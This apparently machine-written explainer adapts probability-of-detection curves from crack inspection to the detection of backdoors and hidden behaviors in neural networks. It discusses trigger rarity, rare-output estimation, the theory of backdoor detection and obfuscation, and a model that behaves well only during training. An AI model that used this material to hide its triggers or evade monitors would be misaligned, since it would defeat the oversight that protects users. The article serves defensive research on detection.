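# What could serve as flaw size when measuring detection of hidden behaviors in neural networks

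## What crack length does in a probability-of-detection curve

A probability-of-detection (POD) curve plots the chance that an inspection method finds a flaw against the flaw's size. Engineers draw these curves in nondestructive evaluation, which examines engine disks, airframes and welds for damage without cutting them open. The flaw is usually a crack, and its size is usually a length. A group from the US Air Force, industry and a research institute drafted the standard handbook on the method in the mid-1980s, according to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, a page by the handbook's first editor. The draft was already the working standard worldwide when the Air Force published it in 1999.

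AI safety researchers face a similar inspection problem with neural networks, which can have hidden behaviors that appear only under narrow conditions and that ordinary testing tends to miss. Many methods now exist for finding such behaviors, but the number a method catches depends on how hard the test cases were, and the field has no agreed quantity, comparable to crack length, for grading them. Such a quantity would be a size variable, which is the variable on the horizontal axis of a POD curve. Crack length is the natural model for one because engineers use it to predict both detection and fracture.

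### From inspection results to a curve

Many inspections record only whether a crack was found. Early studies divided the number of cracks found by the number present, which gives a single detection rate for all crack sizes. Sorting the cracks into size bins helps a little, but the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) points out that narrow bins hold too few cracks to estimate a rate precisely, while wide bins group cracks of very different sizes.

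Analysts now fit one smooth curve to all the results at once. In a common form of the model in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), issued by the standards body of that name, a straight line relates the probability p of a hit to the flaw size a:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ ln a

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a hit, so the odds grow in proportion to crack length a raised to the power b₁. Suppose an inspector finds half of all 1 mm cracks and b₁ is 4. A 2 mm crack then has odds of 16 to 1, a 94% chance of detection, while a 0.5 mm crack has odds of 1 to 16, a 6% chance. The chance of detection reaches 90% at about 1.7 mm.

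To find b₀ and b₁, the analyst takes p for every crack the inspector found and 1 − p for every crack the inspector missed, multiplies them, and picks the two values that make the product largest. This works only if hits and misses overlap in size. If the inspector finds every crack above some length and misses every shorter one, the calculation does not converge. For the same reason, cracks so large that nobody misses them add almost no information about b₀ and b₁. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, a chapter of an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, sets a minimum of 60 cracks for yes-or-no data, spread evenly over the sizes of interest.

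Other instruments return a number. An eddy-current probe, for example, induces currents in the metal and registers how a crack disturbs them. By convention the crack's size is a and the signal is â, or "a-hat". On logarithmic scales the two often follow a straight line with scatter around it (the coefficients here belong to a different line from the one above):

ln â = b₀ + b₁ ln a + error

Assume that the error follows a bell curve centered on zero, with the same standard deviation τ at every size. The inspector reports a crack whenever â exceeds a threshold. The POD at size a is then the share of cracks of that size whose signal lands above the threshold, which means the share whose error exceeds ln(threshold) − b₀ − b₁ ln a. Dividing through by τ and rearranging gives

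POD(a) = Φ((ln a − μ) / σ), with μ = (ln(threshold) − b₀) / b₁ and σ = τ / b₁

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z standard deviations. The value μ is the logarithm of the size at which detection is 50%, and σ sets how gradually the curve climbs. In a worked example in AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a threshold of 165 counts gives a crack 13 thousandths of an inch deep (0.33 mm) a POD of 90%, because nine tenths of the signals from such cracks lie above 165. For the same midpoint and steepness, this curve and the log-odds curve never differ by more than about 0.02, so the choice between them rarely matters.

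Lowering the detection threshold moves the whole POD curve toward smaller cracks, but it also turns more background noise into false calls. In one of the Department of Defense examples, 11% of the noise readings exceed the chosen threshold. A POD curve therefore means little without the false-call rate.

Engineers usually summarize the curve with one number. The crack size that a method detects 90% of the time is called a90. The upper 95% confidence bound on a90, written a90/95, is calculated so that it would exceed the true a90 in 95% of repeats of the experiment.

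Koshti (2017), in *Reliably Detectable Flaw Size for NDE Methods that Use Calibration*, gives a small example from NASA that fits eddy-current signals from 11 cracks in flat plates, using length rather than its logarithm. The 50% point was 0.0284 inch and σ was 0.0099 inch. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, a90 is 0.0284 + 1.28 × 0.0099, or about 0.041 inch (1.05 mm). The a90/95 value is 0.048 inch (1.23 mm). It is larger than a90 because the sample had only 11 cracks, whereas AFGROW recommends at least 30 for signal data.

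The 90 and the 95 are conventions. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* says that nobody has a real interest in a crack that inspectors find only nine times in ten, and that 90/95 was chosen for the aircraft guidelines because stricter figures would have required much larger experiments.

### What the slope decides

This algebra works for any measurable quantity a, not just length, and the slope b₁ determines whether the resulting curve is useful. With scatter τ = 0.5 and a tenfold range of sizes with 50% detection in the middle, POD rises from about 1% to 99% across the range if b₁ is 1, but only from 41% to 59% if b₁ is 0.1. If b₁ is 0, POD is the same at every size, so a carries no information about detection.

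With b₁ = −1, the curve falls from 99% to 1%. The formula still works, but σ is negative and larger flaws are harder to find. For cracks, AFGROW treats a negative σ as a sign of erratic data, either because the specimens covered the wrong range of sizes or because the inspection process was out of control. For an untried size variable, a negative σ could equally be a real finding. One could then reverse the axis, but if danger still rises with the original variable, the method is worst at detecting the most dangerous flaws.

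A relation that rises and then falls is more troublesome. Penetrant inspection relies on a dye that seeps into a crack and then bleeds out to make it visible. A very small crack holds too little dye to show. A very large one may expel its dye during development and also go undetected, according to Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size*. Detection then rises with crack size and falls again, so no single pair of μ and σ can describe it. The Department of Defense warns that if an analyst fits a straight line to such data, software will still draw a curve, but the curve will be wrong. The usual remedies are to transform one of the variables or to restrict the analysis to a range where the relation is linear. A transformation such as the logarithm can straighten a curve only if it always rises.

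Some misses are unrelated to crack size. For example, a tired inspector can overlook a long crack. According to Statistical Engineering, such misses keep the curve from ever reaching 100%, so the standard model, which assumes the curve does reach 100%, cannot represent them correctly.

### Why the same length measures danger

A crack concentrates stress at its tip. Fracture mechanics expresses the severity as the stress intensity factor K:

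K = Y s √(πa)

Here s is the stress in the part away from the crack, a is the crack length, and Y is a number, often close to 1, that depends on the shapes of the part and the crack. Every material has a toughness, the value of K at which a crack runs through it. Setting K equal to the toughness and solving for a gives the critical length:

critical length = (1/π) × (toughness / (Y s))²

Suppose a part has a toughness of 30 MPa√m and is under a stress of 150 MPa, with Y = 1.12 for a short crack running in from an edge. Dividing the toughness by Y times the stress gives 30 / 168, or 0.179. Squaring that and dividing by π gives 0.0102 m, so the part breaks when the crack reaches about 10 mm. Doubling the stress cuts the critical length to a quarter, about 2.5 mm. A 5 mm crack would therefore break a part at the higher stress but not yet break one at the lower stress. Within one part under one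 load, a longer crack is always closer to breaking it.

Cracks also grow with each cycle of loading and unloading. Engineers commonly model the growth per cycle as C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK is the swing in K over the cycle and C and m are constants of the material. Because K rises with length, a crack grows faster as it gets longer. If m is 3, a typical value for metals, and the stress in the example cycles between zero and 150 MPa, a crack that starts at 1 mm takes about 1.7 times as many cycles to reach 10 mm as one that starts at 2 mm.

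Engineers use the reliably detectable crack size to decide when to inspect a part again. As Iowa State University describes, they assume that a part that has just passed inspection still contains a crack of that size, and calculate how many cycles the crack would need to become critical. The next inspection has to come well before then. A common rule sets the interval at half the calculated time, which gives inspectors two chances to find a growing crack. Because the interval depends on what an inspection could have missed, the Department of Defense describes the purpose of a POD study as establishing the largest crack that a method can miss, rather than the smallest it can find.

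The procedure depends on using the same crack length, in millimeters, on the axis of the POD curve and in the formula for K, without conversion.

### Five requirements for a size variable

These uses of length imply five things that any replacement would have to offer.

1. It is measurable without the detector under test. If an analyst used the detector's own signal as the size, every flaw above the threshold would be a hit and every flaw below it a miss, and a worthless detector would show a perfect step. For cracks, the Department of Defense calls for microscopy to within 0.001 inch, and for breaking some specimens open to check the crack's shape. Precision counts too. Random error in the size flattens the fitted line, and if the error varies as much as the true sizes do (both in logarithms), the slope comes out at half its real value.

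2. It rises with detection. The slope b₁ has to be clearly positive across the whole range that matters, with no turn.

3. It rises with danger. Without this, a90/95 would still describe the detector, but nobody could use it to work out how much harm the flaws that slip through might do.

4. It puts different flaws on one scale. Two flaws of equal size should give similar signals, which is how the Department of Defense defines an acceptable measure of size. Its handbook rules out corrosion until somebody finds a measure with that property. It also includes a case in which analysts pooled cracks from four disks and obtained an average curve that matched none of the four.

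5. Someone can estimate it for flaws that nobody planted. Test specimens contain flaws of known size, but the purpose of the exercise is to learn about parts in service. The chance that a part leaves inspection with a crack longer than some length L is the integral, over all lengths above L, of f(a) × (1 − POD(a)), where f(a) describes how common each length is in real parts. AFGROW makes the same point in words: a POD curve alone cannot give the probability of missing a large crack, because that also depends on the sizes of the cracks that are out there.

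A variable can meet either the second or the third requirement without meeting the other. Crack length meets both because a longer crack disturbs the probe more and also weakens the part more. No law guarantees that a measure of flaw size in a neural network will meet both, so experiments have to test whether it does.

### Where length itself falls short

Crack length meets the requirements well enough for aircraft inspection, but not perfectly. According to AFGROW, the chance of detection also depends on the inspector's ability and attitude, the material and geometry of the part, and the crack's location and orientation. POD(a) averages over all of these factors, and much of the scatter τ in effect reflects what length leaves out.

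Crack length leaves out other aspects of the crack's shape. An article in NASA Tech Briefs (2014) notes that length, depth and opening may each relate differently to detectability. For X-ray inspection, it proposes a geometric size parameter intended to rise steadily with POD. ASTM also permits models with several predictors. Detectability also depends on what the flaw consists of. Inclusions, which are specks of foreign material inside the metal, tend to be harder to detect than voids.

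A flaw's origin also affects how detectable it is, which matters for any test that uses planted flaws. Growing real fatigue cracks in specimens is expensive, so inspectors often calibrate their instruments on notches cut by electric discharge. Koshti found that a real 0.052-inch (1.3 mm) crack gave about 49% of the average signal of a notch of the same size. The threshold that reliably caught a crack of that size corresponded to a 0.0168-inch notch, about a third as long. Using the POD curve for notches as the curve for cracks would therefore greatly overstate how well the inspection detects cracks. Notches are still useful because NASA has both kinds of specimen and can measure the ratio between their signals.

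A harmless scratch or irregularity in the grain of the metal can produce a strong signal, and AFGROW lists anomalies that do not impair structural integrity among the causes of extra indications. For this reason, the Department of Defense's ideal curve is a step, with a probability of detection of zero for every flaw below the critical size and 100% for every flaw above it.

Most of these imperfections add scatter without changing the direction of the relation. They increase σ, so the curve climbs more slowly and a90/95 moves to a longer crack, which means paying for more frequent inspections. A candidate measure of flaw size for neural networks can have similar scatter, but it would fail if its slope vanished or changed sign from one kind of flaw to the next.

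### The counterparts in a neural network

A neural network, or model, is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training on examples sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. The model uses the same weights for every input, such as a paragraph of text or a photograph, to compute successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and finally an output. The activations change with the input.

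The flaw here is the hidden behavior, and its trigger is the input condition that switches it on, such as a phrase, a date or a small patch of pixels. A hidden behavior that somebody planted deliberately, with a trigger they chose, is a backdoor. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs but insert a security hole whenever the request mentions one particular company. Other hidden behaviors may arise unintentionally in training, and then nobody has a description of the trigger.

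A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears. An assistant that inserts the hole in 93 of 100 requests naming the company has an ASR of 93%. Danger here means expected harm in use, which is how often the behavior will occur multiplied by the harm each time. ASR does not measure danger, because a backdoor with an ASR of 100% does no harm if no user ever types its trigger.

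A detector is any method that flags a model, or a single input, as showing a hidden behavior. One of the simplest is the linear probe. To build one, a researcher records the model's activations on labeled examples, such as inputs with and without the trigger, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. For a new input, the weighted sum is a score that corresponds to â, and a threshold converts it into a hit or a miss.

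Researchers often summarize detectors of this kind by their AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random flawed case above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. With ten flawed and ten clean cases there are 100 pairs, and if the flawed case has the higher score in 86 of them, the AUROC is 0.86. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most flawed cases when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width whose centers lie 1.5 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is about 0.86, but a threshold that flags 5% of clean cases catches only 44% of flawed ones, and a threshold that flags 1% catches only 20%.

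AUROC also doesn't show how detection varies with flaw size. It averages over the test set's mix of easy and hard cases, so a detector can score ten points higher on an easier set without being any better. The Department of Defense lists the inability to account for target size as one of two deficiencies of the ROC curve, from which AUROC is calculated.

A POD study also needs specimens. For neural networks, these are test models that researchers train either with or without a particular hidden behavior, to see which ones the detector flags. The clean models correspond to uncracked metal and are used to measure the false-alarm rate. In metal inspection, the sample size is the number of different cracks, and AFGROW states that inspecting the same crack again does not increase it. By the same logic, running a thousand prompts on one backdoored model amounts to inspecting one flaw a thousand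 times. A planted backdoor is also closer to a machined notch than to a fatigue crack, and it may give a stronger or weaker signal than a behavior that arose unplanned. NASA could measure its 49% because it had real cracks of known length to compare with the notches. Researchers can't make that comparison for networks until someone can say what it would mean for a planted and an unplanned behavior to be the same size.

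## Trigger rarity

The simplest way to look for a hidden behavior is to run the model on many prompts and read the outputs. This works only if some of the prompts contain the trigger, so an obvious first candidate for flaw size is trigger rarity, meaning how small a share of inputs contains the trigger. A behavior with a common trigger is a large flaw, and one with a rare trigger is a small flaw. For this kind of test, a short calculation gives the probability of detection (POD) curve, so there is no need to fit it to specimens.

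### The curve for testing by sampling

Suppose testers draw prompts independently from a distribution in which a share e of prompts contain the trigger. When the trigger is present, the behavior appears with probability q, its attack success rate. A grader, who may be a person or another model, reads each output and recognizes the behavior with probability s, the grader's sensitivity. A single prompt exposes the behavior only if all three things happen, which has probability e × q × s. All n prompts fail to expose it with probability (1 − eqs)^n, so

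POD = 1 − (1 − eqs)^n

If a behavior always follows its trigger and the grader never misses it (q = s = 1), testers who use 10,000 prompts will almost certainly find a trigger that occurs in 1 prompt in 1,000. Their chance of finding it falls to 63% for a trigger that occurs in 1 prompt in 10,000, 9.5% for 1 in 100,000, and 1% for 1 in a million.

Setting POD to 90% and solving for e gives 1 − 0.1^(1/n), which is very close to 2.3/n. This is the counterpart of a90. With 10,000 test prompts, testers therefore have a 90% chance of finding a trigger that occurs in about 2.3 of every 10,000 prompts. If the model handles a billion prompts from the same distribution, that trigger will occur about 230,000 times. The number of occurrences is about 2.3 times the ratio of uses to test prompts, so reducing it to one occurrence in a billion uses would take about 2.3 billion test prompts.

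Imperfect values of q and s both make detection harder, but they affect danger differently. If q is 0.93 and s is 0.8, the 90% point moves to a trigger frequency of about 3.1 in 10,000, and the behavior appears about 288,000 times over a billion uses. The whole increase from 230,000 comes from the grader. A lower attack success rate makes the behavior harder to find, but it also makes the behavior appear less often in use, in the same proportion, so the number of appearances at the 90% point doesn't change. The product eq, the rate at which the behavior occurs, is therefore a better size variable for this test than trigger rarity, which is a good substitute only among behaviors with similar success rates.

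POD rises from 10% to 90% as eqs grows by a factor of about 22, whatever the number of prompts. On a logarithmic axis, adding prompts therefore shifts the curve toward rarer triggers without changing its shape. In the terms used for cracks, the slope is positive everywhere.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. A test set of 10,000 prompts might consist of 100 topics with 100 paraphrases each. If the trigger is a topic, the testers have in effect drawn only 100 prompts, and the 90% point is a trigger that appears in 2.3% of topics. Repeating the same prompt gives an unreliable behavior more chances to appear, but it can't add a trigger that the prompt lacks. For a fixed number of runs, fresh prompts always give at least as high a POD as repeats.

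False alarms also limit how far sampling can go. If the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000, a run of 10,000 prompts yields about ten false flags, against an average of 2.3 true ones for a behavior that the run has a 90% chance of catching, and someone has to examine every flag. Rarer behaviors need more prompts, and the number of false flags grows in proportion.

### Software faults have a size of the same kind

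Software engineers faced a similar problem long before large language models existed. A coding mistake causes a failure only on runs whose inputs reach it. A single wrong character can crash every run, while a page of bad code may do nothing for years because no user's input reaches it. The amount of faulty code is therefore a poor guide to how much trouble a fault will cause, so reliability engineers describe a fault by its failure rate, the chance that a run in ordinary use will set it off.

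Failure rate serves both of the purposes that crack length serves. A fault with failure rate λ survives n test runs with probability of about exp(−λn), and if it survives, it causes λ failures per run in use. Multiplying the two gives the failures to expect from that fault, averaged over whether testing catches it:

expected failures per use = λ × exp(−λn)

A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per use adds the most expected failures after n test runs when λ equals 1/n, and it then adds about 0.37/n per use. After 10,000 test runs, no single fault adds more than about 37 expected failures per million uses. Testing usually catches faults with much higher rates, and those with much lower rates rarely cause a failure. Most of the benefit of debugging therefore comes from fixing a few high-rate faults that show up early. After that, a repair may not be worth making, since it can introduce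 a new fault.

However, the limit applies to one fault at a time. If a program has a thousand faults, each with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten thousand test runs would reveal about 95 of them. The other 905 would together make the program fail about once in 110 uses. Similarly, a low POD for each rare behavior in a neural network is reassuring only if there are few such behaviors and none does far more harm per occurrence than the rest.

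### The same behavior has many rarities

Using trigger rarity as flaw size assumes that testers and users draw inputs from the same distribution. A 2 mm crack is the same length on the test bench and in flight, but a trigger's frequency is defined only for a given set of inputs.

The coding assistant that inserts a security hole whenever a request mentions one particular company has a trigger that could be rare in testing but common in use. The name might appear in one in a million coding requests overall, so testers who sample 10,000 of those have a 1% chance of finding the behavior. But the name might appear in half the requests from the company's own programmers, and the harm depends on that rate. If a trigger is k times as common in use as in testing, the number of occurrences at the 90% point is also k times as high, and in this example k is 500,000.

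The danger of a crack also depends on the load, which engineers usually know. But nobody can calculate k for an unidentified trigger.

Deliberate misuse is the extreme case, because an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt. If the attacker chose a random string of 12 lowercase letters, one of about 95 quadrillion possibilities, a sample of ordinary text almost certainly won't contain it. The trigger's rarity in testing therefore measures how well the attacker hid the backdoor, but doesn't predict how often the attacker will use it.

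The shift can also happen without an attacker. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss a model that uses clues to distinguish training from deployment and behaves well only in training. Inputs with signs of deployment would be rare in testing and normal afterward. They suggest building a test distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every input the model could meet in use. The bad behavior would then have a nonzero probability under the test distribution, but probably one far too small to find by sampling, so testers would need another way to estimate it.

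### Estimating probabilities beyond the sample

A behavior can be rare because its trigger is rare, or because an ordinary prompt produces it only once in thousands of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied the second kind of rarity by giving 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, another open model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same single-answer rate as Llama-3.1-8B, but a lower rate over 10,000 tries, at 63.9%.

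Angell and colleagues then estimated such probabilities with far fewer samples. They used importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered copy of the model that often gives harmful answers. Each answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered copy answers harmfully half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate for the original is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the altered copy would contain about 250 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

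Angell and colleagues made the altered copy by adding to the model's activations a fixed direction that pushes the model toward harmful answers. They report that this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so rarity depends on the exact wording even for a single request.

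Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using the altered copy. Their method pauses the model partway through many answers, duplicates the unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. They say direct sampling would need around a million samples to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000. That would give about ten occurrences, enough to estimate the probability to within roughly 30%.

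Those methods estimate the probability for a prompt the testers already have. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would happen on prompts that nobody had tested yet. They started from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior. If the prompts in use have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one occurrence is

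1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This becomes the sampling formula for a perfect grader if every prompt has the average probability. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63%.

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues assumed that −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompts, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. If the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent then shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−5, the exponent has shrunk to 5/6 of its size. Another tenfold increase should bring it to about −4.2 and the next to about −3.5, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have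 a probability of about 3 in 10,000.

To test this, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. To save computation, in most of these experiments the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

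Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Their forecast works only if the risk rises gradually from prompt to prompt, and with a planted backdoor it may not. The coding assistant's chance of inserting the hole might be near zero on every request that omits the company's name and 93% on every request that includes it. The ten riskiest prompts in a sample without the name would then provide no information about the backdoor, unless prompts close to the trigger partly activate it.

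Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied triggers that almost never appear in a sample. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as sequences of random Python tokens ending in a colon. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The rare event was the model ranking a chosen token as the most likely next one. For each model and distribution, they measured the true probabilities by running 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, and kept up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

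Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the chosen token likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, uses 65,536 random inputs and doesn't need any of them to make the token likely. It splits the model's last activation on each input into the part along one important direction and the remainder. It then pairs every part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the two pieces vary independently.

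Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. On the four-layer model, the better search method had an average loss of 1.48, the decomposition 2.16, and the best constant guess 2.62. An estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high would have a loss of 1.48. The scores make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

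Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice, so they repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no input at all and returned an estimate of zero. The decomposition tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which moves step by step through the space of activations toward the rare event, had less bias but more scatter. It did as well as the decomposition or better when errors in both directions counted about equally, but did worse when underestimates counted much more heavily.

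Estimating a trigger's probability as zero because a search failed is an especially serious error in backdoor detection, since it makes the best-hidden trigger look like no trigger. Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case in which search has to fail. A model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A backdoor that activates only on a secret password could defeat a search in the same way.

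There is some evidence that calculation can be more efficient than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that achieves this without any samples for a simple type of wide network with random weights. The result covers only untrained networks, so it does not yet apply to a model that has learned a hidden behavior.

These methods only partly provide a way to measure rarity for unplanted flaws. For a planted backdoor, researchers know the trigger and can count how often it occurs in a body of text without using the detector. For an unplanted behavior, they can at best estimate how often it occurs, and every method here requires them to define the behavior first, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. The methods therefore can't estimate the rate of a behavior that nobody has thought of.

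### When rarer triggers are easier to catch

In the cases so far, a rarer trigger has always meant a lower chance of detection, because the tester had to come across it. A monitor that checks each input as it arrives doesn't have to search for the trigger. It receives the trigger when someone uses it, and only has to detect that something is wrong. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case as a game between an attacker and a defender.

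The game concerns functions that give a yes-or-no answer to each input. The attacker first chooses an input distribution and an original function f from an agreed class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, which must give the wrong answer on the trigger and differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f* and the trigger. The defender can examine the function completely and run it on other random inputs, and must then say which pair it received. Guessing succeeds half the time.

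With unlimited computing time, the best defender wins with probability

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Functions that say yes to every number above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, because no such function can say yes to 3 and no to 5.

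The defender gets closer to certainty as ε shrinks. In the proof, the defender runs the suspect function on m − 1 random inputs and uses the outputs to predict what a normal function in the class would output on the suspect input. A known prediction method errs with probability at most VC/m. If the suspect function's output differs from the prediction, the defender has reason to suspect a backdoor.

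A prediction can go wrong if the sample includes an input on which f* differs from f. The defender therefore keeps the sample size m to about 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains such an input. The defender repeats the procedure many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. Since most samples contain no such input, the vote comes out as if the defender had learned from the original function. A rarer backdoor allows larger samples, which give better predictions.

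The inequalities in the proof give figures for a class with a VC dimension of 100. The table lists them next to the chance of finding the same behavior with 10,000 random prompts.

| Share of inputs affected | Found by 10,000 random prompts | Defender flags the trigger, at least | Defender's false alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 80% | 10% |
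| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 98% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

If trigger frequency is used as flaw size, whether detection improves or worsens with size depends on the inspection method. Detection by sampling rises as the trigger becomes more frequent, but the defender's guarantee falls.

Christiano and colleagues give a second example in which the defender doesn't need to learn anything. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a leaf that comes after 30 questions receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ending that deep. Suppose the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2^50. The trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must then add up to at least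 50. Because the trigger is random, its depth in the original is almost certainly 20 or less, so its depth in the backdoored tree is almost certainly 30 or more. The defender only has to check how deep the suspect input goes. Each halving of ε adds one question to the required total, so the signal gets stronger as the trigger gets rarer.

Both arguments depend on the trigger being chosen at random. The prediction method's low error rate is an average over random inputs, so an attacker who could pick the trigger would pick one where prediction fails. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, in the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, the attacker could choose an f that returns 1 on the trigger and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with one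 special input and a suspect input that isn't it, and so couldn't tell the two cases apart, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

Real attackers choose their triggers. Christiano and colleagues say that when a model learns to behave well only in training, the trigger comes from the training process and is not drawn at random either. They find a learning-based defense unsatisfying in that case because a similar learning process produced the problem.

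The guarantee is also far from practical for large networks. The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, and a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. With a VC dimension of a billion, the inequalities would guarantee 90% detection only for backdoors that affect fewer than about 1 input in 200 billion. Limits on the defender's computing time can also remove the advantage that rarity gives. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a general circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even though the backdoor affects only one input out of 2^n, where n is the input's length in bits.

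The theorem shows that rarity doesn't by itself make a flaw hard to detect, though it doesn't show that monitors for language models catch rare triggers more easily. A rare trigger is hard for a tester to find by chance, but its rarity can help a monitor recognize it when it appears in an input. Christiano and colleagues also cite earlier work by other researchers showing that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect if the defender must judge the model without any suspect input.

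Unlike a POD curve for cracks, a curve against trigger rarity therefore needs a label showing whether the inspector samples inputs, examines the model alone, or checks inputs as they arrive. Sampling also requires a stated input distribution. For a developer who samples before release and monitors afterward, triggers of intermediate rarity may be the hardest to catch. In the example with a VC dimension of 100, the guaranteed upper limit on the chance that both checks miss is highest, at about 7%, for behaviors that affect about 1 input in 10,000.

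## Strength of the behavior when triggered

The strength of a hidden behavior, or its effect size, is how much the trigger changes the model's output. It differs from trigger rarity, which describes how often the behavior has a chance to appear. One backdoor may replace every triggered answer with an insult, while another makes an insult only slightly more likely. Strength is a plausible measure of flaw size because a larger change in behavior should require a larger change inside the model, which a detector could pick up.

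### Three measures of strength

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), but it can mislead on its own because some behaviors also appear without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, therefore measures the rate both with and without the trigger. Suppose one model complies with 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and 60% without it, while another complies with 80% with the trigger and 2% without it. The trigger adds 30 percentage points in the first model and 78 in the second, so the second has the stronger backdoor despite its lower ASR.

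ASR also records only whether the behavior appeared. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a trigger can change that probability a great deal without changing the output. Suppose a trigger raises a target word from 1 in 10,000 to 40%, but another word has 45% and the model always picks the most likely one. The ASR is then 0%, but it would be 100% whether the target word reached 51% or 99.9%. The shift in the target word's log-odds distinguishes all three cases, since it is 8.8 at 40%, 9.3 at 51% and 16.1 at 99.9%.

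The third measure is the size of the internal change. Researchers can add the trigger to an input and measure how far the activations move, or compare the model with the version from before the backdoor was added. Comparing versions doesn't require the trigger, but it also measures any other changes made in training.

### Why a stronger behavior might leave a stronger trace

A language model scores each word with a weighted sum of the entries in its final activation. The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. To raise that logarithm by Δ, the trigger has to move the final activation by at least Δ/L, where L is the length of the difference between the two words' weight vectors.

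If L is 2 and the trigger shifts the log ratio by 8, the activation moves at least 4 units in the relevant direction. If ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 2 along that direction, a 4-unit move puts the triggered inputs two standard deviations away, and a probe there has an AUROC of 0.92. If the trigger shifts the log ratio by only 4, the minimum move is one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

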